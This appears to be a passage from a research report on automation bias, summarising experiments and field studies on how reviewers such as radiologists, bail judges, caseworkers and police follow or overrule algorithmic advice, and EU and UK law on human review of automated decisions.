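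Participants could not look again, because the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared. The system's errors were also on pairs that had been difficult for a real program. But *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested a system that was wrong only on the pairs people find easiest, which they normally get right more than 89% of the time. Participants still often failed to correct its errors, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

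People in these experiments trusted the system too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. Telling them to trust it less in general would have helped them catch more of its errors but lowered their own scores. They needed to know which answers to doubt, and they could not learn that from the system's overall accuracy.

### Doctors and teachers with wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even professionals, who know far more about their subject than a volunteer knows about strangers' faces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made twelve of the other forty wrong.

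| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The harm from the wrong suggestions was probably smaller than the drop, because some of the 80% was due to the right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without advice. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, while wrong advice pushed it significantly below their unaided level.

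Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with randomly assigned access to a large language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those with only the usual resources, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

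These studies do not show whether people would have treated a colleague's advice differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

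If teachers had left the harsh mark alone, they would have been three points away from the fair one. On average, they ended up 1.4 points away when the mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points away when it came from AI. So they corrected about half of the error in both cases, but somewhat less when they thought a machine had made it. The researchers estimate the difference at 22%, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. For lenient marks, the source made no significant difference.

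The teachers had a lower opinion of the AI grader than of the human one, just as the students had underrated the flight aid. Yet the teachers left more of the AI's harsh grading uncorrected. If benefits officials behave the same way, reviewers would be worst at catching the errors that hurt claimants. One experiment with school marks is weak evidence for that, but a 2024 Harvard Business School field experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues points the same way. Its 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, and AI advice influenced them most when it recommended rejection.

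### Is the machine special?

Several experiments suggest that a machine's advice is no more persuasive than a person's. In Howard and colleagues' study, more volunteers distrusted other people's judgment of faces than a computer's, but the human and computer labels swayed them equally.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports the most relevant null result for public agencies. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs that it might be wrong. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil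 servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

The null result is good evidence that officials do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. But it does not show that they catch errors, since they may defer equally to both and miss the mistakes of both. If so, replacing the algorithm with a human analyst would not make the next reviewer more independent.

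The trust game and the harsh marks are evidence on the other side. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) adds to that evidence with experiments in which 977 people screened research abstracts. An AI appraisal strongly biased their decisions, while the journal's prestige had little influence. The answer probably depends on the task and on what people believe machines are good at.

Whether people catch a machine's errors may also depend on what they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An introductory course could therefore make some reviewers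 worse at catching errors. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who know a lot about it may differ in other ways.

### Which remedies work

Reviewers who record their own view before they see the machine's leave evidence of what they thought independently. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding confidence scores until an examiner has recorded a decision, and documenting any later change. This would show the machine's influence but might not prevent it. All the participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment judged first, and many still abandoned correct answers. No group saw the system's answer at the start, so the experiment can't show whether judging first helped.

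An institution could go further and send every disagreement to a third person, without letting the reviewer switch answers first. In 100 cases like Hua and colleagues' face pairs, the system would be wrong in about 8, and a reviewer who had not seen its answers would disagree with it in 3 or 4 of those. The reviewer would also disagree with about 30 of its correct answers, so the third person would have to settle about 34 cases to catch 3 or 4 errors. That is a lot of work for an airport queue, but little compared with 163 days in jail. A reviewer as good as the specialist examiners would probably raise fewer false alarms.

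**A second person.** Skitka also reports an experiment in which 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Pairs made no fewer errors than people working alone. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so an undistracted partner might have helped more. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

**Reminders and warnings.** In the same experiment, some students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. It had no significant effect, which does not bode well for the standard warning on face search results. Telling students in training that they must check the aid did not significantly help either. What did help was explaining how people come to rely too much on automation, and describing the two kinds of error:

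| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students can check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check the aid, and learn about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

This is a useful improvement for a few minutes' work, and it supports Fargo's decision to include automation bias in its training. But the best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce errors of omission. The students did the task immediately after the training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of what looks like over-reliance.

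**Accountability.** Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some professional pilots feel accountable for how they used automation in simulated flights. This had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whether or not they were in that group. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an agency can't assume that adding a signature line will make reviewers more careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there. An honest reviewer's account of what they checked may therefore be wrong, and a log of which records they opened would be better evidence.

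**Explanations.** A written reason can make a bad recommendation more convincing, even though it should help a reviewer find the flaw. Lane and colleagues gave some evaluators only an AI recommendation and others a recommendation with a written rationale. Those who saw rationales were more likely to follow the AI, but they chose no better than those who saw only the recommendation. Both groups chose better than evaluators without AI. In an older experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

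Reasons may help more if the reviewer can check them, as a Dutch official could have checked the distance to a nursery. This is a guess worth testing, since none of these experiments compared checkable reasons with uncheckable ones.

Years in the job made no difference to passport officers' accuracy, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues therefore suggest testing staff on realistic candidate lists and choosing those who do well. The specialist examiners' results are encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and they may have been good at the task before they were trained. Selecting staff this way would also leave fewer reviewers, so either the queue would grow or the institution would have to run fewer searches.

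### Laboratory tasks and real casework

Most of these tasks are easier than real casework in one respect, because participants already had the evidence they needed to catch the machine's errors. The students had gauges that were always right, and the teachers had a list of correct answers. The evidence that would have cleared Angela Lipps was in bank records in another state, and somebody had to decide to ask for it. Participants also didn't have to meet a target like naviHealth's.

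On the other hand, a detective or a doctor has more reason to be careful than a student earning course credit, and can usually take longer. They can also look at a picture again or call someone. But higher stakes and professional experience don't guarantee better judgments, as the passport officers and radiologists show.

The biggest difference between these experiments and real work may be how often there is something to find. The machine was wrong in 12% of the flight events and 30% of the later mammograms, and the person being searched for was on half of White and colleagues' candidate lists. By one estimate they cite, only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average for their participants, would come across a fraud about once every seven working days. People who rarely find anything tend to miss more of what is there, so real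 catch rates could be lower than those in the laboratory. White and colleagues suggest measuring real catch rates by inserting known matches into the lists officers already check at work.

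## Judges, Caseworkers and Doctors Who Overrule the Machine

People in laboratory experiments often follow a machine's wrong advice, but many professionals are less obedient at work. Judges in Utah departed from a risk tool's recommendation in more than half of their cases, and in some hospitals doctors dismiss over nine in ten drug warnings. Spanish police, however, keep the computer's rating in about 95% of domestic violence cases. In a few of these settings, researchers could check whether overruling the machine improved decisions, and often it did not.

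### Bail judges and their old habits

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and whether to demand a cash deposit first. Many courts give the judge a recommendation and a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime.

Kentucky made a risk tool a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and gradually returned to their old habits. Such averages can hide large differences between judges, since a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that some follow a tool's advice most of the time and others only rarely.

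Two randomised trials measured what happens when judges see the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on four counties in Utah. Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends release or something stricter under local rules. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in a random half. The percentages below follow from their published counts:

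| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool recommended against simple release | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, without seeing the recommendation | 25% | 82% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, after seeing it | 26% | 76% |
| Judge and tool disagreed, without the judge seeing it | 30% | 58% |
| Judge and tool disagreed, after the judge saw it | 24% | 52% |

The tool was about equally strict in both places, but Dane County's judges were more lenient than the tool and Utah's were far harsher. In each trial, judges disagreed with the tool about six percentage points less often when they saw its recommendation. When the tool recommended release in Utah, judges granted release 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28% of the time after seeing it.

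Judges in Utah overrode 52% of the machine's recommendations, but judges who had never seen the recommendations departed from them even more often. Most of these "overrides" therefore don't look like a response to the machine. The judges did roughly what they would have done without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research across several fields, likewise concludes that such tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

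### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used a program that searches public records and scores each family from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the county will place a child outside the home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

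For part of the tool's first years, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory," but only 57% of those where the correct score would not have triggered the label. They were even better at compensating for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests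 that the hotline workers had good reasons for their decisions.

The workers had paid some attention to the tool. After the launch, they still investigated about 45% of all referrals, but they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58%.

This is the best field evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors, although these errors were unusually easy to catch. The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they had the information the program had lost. Michigan's fraud investigators did not have this advantage, because they averaged wages just as the computer did. Allegheny's workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, since a family with a true score of 17 differs little from one with a score of 18.

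### Dismissed drug warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses that are too high for a patient's kidneys. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", in which doctors see so many pointless warnings that they stop reading them.

But a dismissed warning may also be one that the doctor read and rightly rejected. A patient may have taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescriptions at an academic medical centre, Karen Nanji and colleagues had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate:

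| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that monitored only the override rate would think its doctors handled allergy and kidney alerts equally well. One possible reason for the difference is that allergy lists contain many old or mild reactions, which doctors can safely disregard. A kidney warning may require the doctor to work out a new dose, which takes longer than dismissing it.

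### Spain's VioGén ratings

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, police enter answers to a questionnaire into a system called VioGén. It rates her risk of further violence, and the protection she gets depends on the rating. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports that officers can raise the rating by hand. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that officers keep the computed rating in 95% of cases.

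Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reverse-engineered VioGén without access to the system. It had offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, without result. Eticas calls this the first of its "adversarial" audits (Eticas, 2024). Only 35% of the women it interviewed knew their own risk score, so most could not have challenged it.

A 95% approval rate doesn't prove that officers rubber-stamp the ratings. Officers also fill in the questionnaire, so one who fears for a woman may influence her rating through the answers. But a 5% override rate does limit how many errors officers can catch afterwards. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) cites Spanish figures showing that about 14% of women rated at low risk later reported being harmed again. If 14 of 100 women rated at low risk will be attacked again and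 officers raise five of the ratings, they will miss at least nine of the 14, however good their judgment.

Lobna Hemid was one of the women rated at low risk, in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent a night in custody and stabbed her to death seven weeks after his release.

A police rating can also influence decisions outside the police. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother, Itziar P., who asked a judge to stop her daughters' father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls.

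These cases are terrible, but they don't prove that officers would have done better by trusting their own judgment, because even an accurate system will give a low rating to some women who are later attacked. A 2019 study by Juan José Medina Ariza and colleagues found that a DASH checklist, another tool for assessing domestic violence, was "at best, weakly predictive" of further victimisation. Medina Ariza told The Markup that published research on VioGén has been fairly positive. But critics point out that VioGén's evaluators work on the tool with the government.

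The most useful evidence would be what happened to the women whose ratings police raised. If they suffered more attacks than other women with the same computed rating, despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed a real danger that the computed rating missed. As of August 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

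### Do overrides make decisions better?

Bail decisions are hard to evaluate. If a judge releases a man and he commits a crime, the error is visible, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city. The court assigned 37,855 cases to 62 judges more or less at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Outcomes for the people lenient judges released therefore suggest what the people strict judges detained would have done if released.

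The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't score worse merely for being lenient. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again, the researchers compare that result with the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks as safest. If only 14 of those 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

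Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, this comes to about ten overrides toward detention and nine toward release in every 100 cases. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

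The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, but seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

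A court could not easily use this result to let only its best judges override. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones are best. The method also assumes that judges care only about missed court dates and new crimes, as the law there requires, so a judge who released a single mother out of sympathy for her children might count as unskilled.

The Dane County results seem at first to contradict these findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions, mainly because they would have imposed bail on more people who would not have offended. Showing judges the recommendations made no significant difference to their accuracy.

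Angelova and colleagues tested how well an algorithm ranked defendants at whatever release rate the judge chose, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool's recommendations at its own threshold, which was stricter than the judges'. A strict threshold produces many false alarms when the outcome it is meant to prevent is rare. If 5 in 100 defendants would commit a violent crime, a tool that recommends bail for 36 of them must be wrong about at least 31, while a judge who imposes bail on 25 must be wrong about at least 20. A tool can therefore rank people better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations, which a court could fix by changing the threshold.

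Some overrides are reasonable even when the score is right. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. A judge may agree that a defendant is likely to be arrested again and still see no point in requiring cash bail.

Evidence from other professions is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees, and another that found no measurable medical justification in most cases where doctors departed from heart-treatment guidelines. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

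### Default, effort, blame and private information

A reviewer might accept the machine's answer because it is the default, because overriding it takes work, or because a mistaken override would bring blame. Or the reviewer might simply know nothing that the machine doesn't. The settings differ in these respects, though the rates are only roughly comparable:

| Setting | Default | Work needed to override | What the reviewer may know and the machine doesn't | Share overridden |
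|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts | The order waits | Often a click or a short reason | How the patient has tolerated the drug | 49–96% |
| Utah bail | None, as the judge must decide | Little | The officer's account of the arrest | 52% |
| "Mandatory" cases in Allegheny County | Investigation | A supervisor's approval | The call and the correct records | 34% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | None, as the judge must decide | Little | Notes on health, housing and the charges | 18% |
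| VioGén | The computed level stands | Changing the level, then providing more protection | What the woman was like in person | 5% |

None of the four causes explains the whole table. Spanish officers may meet the woman in person and still rarely override the rating, while Utah's judges worked from paper files and disagreed with the tool very often. Effort fits the two extremes, since dismissing an alert is easy and raising a VioGén level commits the police to more work. But Allegheny's hotline workers needed permission to override and still did so more often than mid-Atlantic judges, who didn't need it. Blame probably pushes people in much the same direction everywhere, because a missed danger usually causes more outrage than an unnecessary precaution. That should discourage doctors from dismissing warnings, but they dismiss a great many of them.

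Comparisons within a single setting are more informative because most other things stay the same. The best evidence of this kind concerns **blame**. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The tool and the work needed to override it presumably hadn't changed. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely moved, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

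A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves had not changed. Albright suggests that judges had less to lose from a mistake because they could put some of the blame on the recommendation. That is plausible, but the recommendation might also have persuaded some judges that the risk was acceptable.

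In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large courts described invoking scores selectively to justify harsh decisions under public and workload pressure. If a judge cites the score only when it supports a decision already made, how often judges agree with the score is a poor measure of its influence.

Private information affects which cases people override and whether they are right to. In Allegheny County, families with displayed scores between 11 and 15 had the same default, and closing their cases took the same work. But workers investigated those with understated scores about twice as often, which is hard to explain unless they learned something from the call or the records. The bail study also supports this, because the best and worst judges overrode at similar rates but used different information.

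The available data cannot separate the effect of a default from the effect of the effort needed to override it. Allegheny County's "mandatory" label makes investigation the default and also requires a supervisor's approval to close the case. VioGén's computed level stands unless an officer does the work of changing it. Allegheny County could separate the two effects by keeping the label on every high-scoring case but requiring approval to close only a random half of them. Habit, a fifth possible cause, may explain Kentucky's drift and much of the difference between Utah and Dane County better than any of the other four.

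A change to a US immigration tool shows how strong these influences can be together. The tool used to recommend either detaining or releasing each person, but in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detention much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The pull of the default and the effort of overriding it could both explain this, as could fear of blame under a new administration that wanted more detention. A lack of private information could not explain it, because officers presumably knew as much about the people they assessed in July as in May.

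## The SCHUFA Judgment and the Law on Human Review

Spanish police accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time, but an officer formally makes every decision. The officer's role has mattered legally because European law restricted decisions made by computers alone but barely restricted decisions made by people who nearly always agree with a computer. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this gap in a case about a refused loan. Newer laws specify what kind of human review an institution needs, though critics doubt that such rules protect anyone.

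### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

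Whether the rule applies depends largely on the word "solely". It clearly covers a lender whose computer rejects applications automatically. If the lender has an employee click "confirm" on each rejection, it can argue that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines they revised in 2018, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. But guidelines do not bind courts, and a rejected applicant cannot see what the employee did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

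Companies could also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one calculated a score and another refused the loan.

Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction. Neither law covers military targeting.

### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other clients information about people's creditworthiness. Its score uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added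 that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The answer, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. It took the conditions in Article 22 one at a time:

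1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure". The court read this broadly enough to cover a calculated probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score without a human, and nobody disputed this.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

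The judgment places the decision at an earlier step, when the score is calculated. A bank employee can still sign the refusal, but signing it afterwards does not make the score any less automated.

The court also considered who could explain the refusal. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have had to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

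The judgment did not ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but not how they produce one. The contract exception would probably not help SCHUFA either, since the loan contract is between the customer and the bank.

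### When a score decides the outcome

The phrase "draws strongly" is vague. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use the scores. Other courts will have to establish how institutions use other scores, and a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to how much a score influences decisions.

Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first bank, staff who had not seen the score would have refused 90 of those 97 because of the applicants' incomes and debts. At the second, they would have refused 40. The score changed 7 outcomes at the first bank and 57 at the second, but both banks' records show 97 refusals. To tell the banks apart, someone would have to hide the score from staff in a random sample of cases, as researchers did with bail recommendations in Dane County,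 Wisconsin.

People have rights under Article 22 whenever a computer determines the outcome, even if the score is accurate.

It is less clear how the judgment applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. The argument about who could explain the refusal does not apply there, because the organisation has all the information. Laux and Ruschemeier nonetheless read the judgment broadly, so that a decision can count as automated whenever it rests decisively on an automated result, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. The Dutch childcare model would be a difficult case under this reading. A high score sent a family's application to an official, who cut or stopped the benefit 60 to 70% of the time, well short of "almost all".

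A bank could respond to the judgment by giving the score less weight. Applicants would benefit if staff began to look seriously at payslips and rent records, but not if the bank only rewrote its policy to say that staff consider the whole application.

### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

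In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, although it had disclosed nothing more. The customer sued again, and the next court appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

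The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal trade secrets.

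Such an explanation could be very effective against errors in the data. Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of hiding wages because it had spread their earnings evenly over a quarter. If the agency had told a claimant that she would have passed the check had its records shown no wages in the last eight weeks, she could have seen at once that it had assigned her wages to the wrong weeks. The explanation would be less useful against a score that rests on correct data but predicts badly. A customer who learns that she would have passed at another address still does not know how often people at her address fail to pay.

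The right also depends on people using it, and few would persist as long as the Austrian customer did. She won her first ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later, in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

The CJEU derived this right to an explanation from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine human reviewer may therefore have less to explain, even if the reviewer almost always agrees with the software. The EU's AI Act partly makes up for this with a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems.

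### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the reviewer's working conditions more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, credit, public benefits and migration. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The maker must also enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

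Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find that it makes the system's maker responsible for dealing with automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but an insurer using the software decides how many files a reviewer must finish in an hour. They argue that the insurer should share the duty.

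A maker might also treat a printed notice as enough to make people aware of automation bias. In Skitka's flight experiment, on-screen reminders had no significant effect but a short lesson on the bias helped, so awareness may be useful if it is taught properly. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would make a bare notice harder to defend.

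Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong approval does not prove bias. The reviewer may have been unlucky, or the right answer may be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. This would expose extreme cases such as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, but not a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file and then defers to the machine.

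An organisation can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR, because even a well-trained reviewer may base the decision almost entirely on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's system is probably too simple to count as AI under the Act.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes identifying a person by matching their face against a database without their active involvement. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the main users of such systems, so the exception could exempt much of the use the rule would otherwise cover.

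"Separately" is the most important word in the rule, because a second reviewer who simply follows the first catches nothing new. But even reviewers who work separately can make the same mistake, because the wrong person on a candidate list often looks like the culprit. Two officers comparing Angela Lipps's licence with the photograph on the fake card might both have judged them a match. Her bank records would have been much better evidence than a second officer's comparison of the photographs.

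None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as policing and credit. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Older systems intended for public authorities generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install a credit model in 2029 without complying with Article 14, if the model first went on sale in early 2027 and its design has not changed.

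### Britain's "meaningful" involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This addresses cases where an employee only clicks "confirm". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes scores that predict behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what does or does not qualify.

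The same Act lets organisations make most automated decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. If a British court finds that a lender's human review was a formality, the lender will usually have to offer these safeguards, whereas the same finding in the EU could make the decision unlawful.

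British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. They could find that a bank employee was meaningfully involved in refusing a loan and that the credit agency made no decision. The British wording focuses on what the employee did, which is the right thing to examine if the aim is to catch errors, but is harder for an applicant to establish without the bank's records.

### Ben Green's objection

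In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can do the job they are given. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the reviewer when those systems fail.

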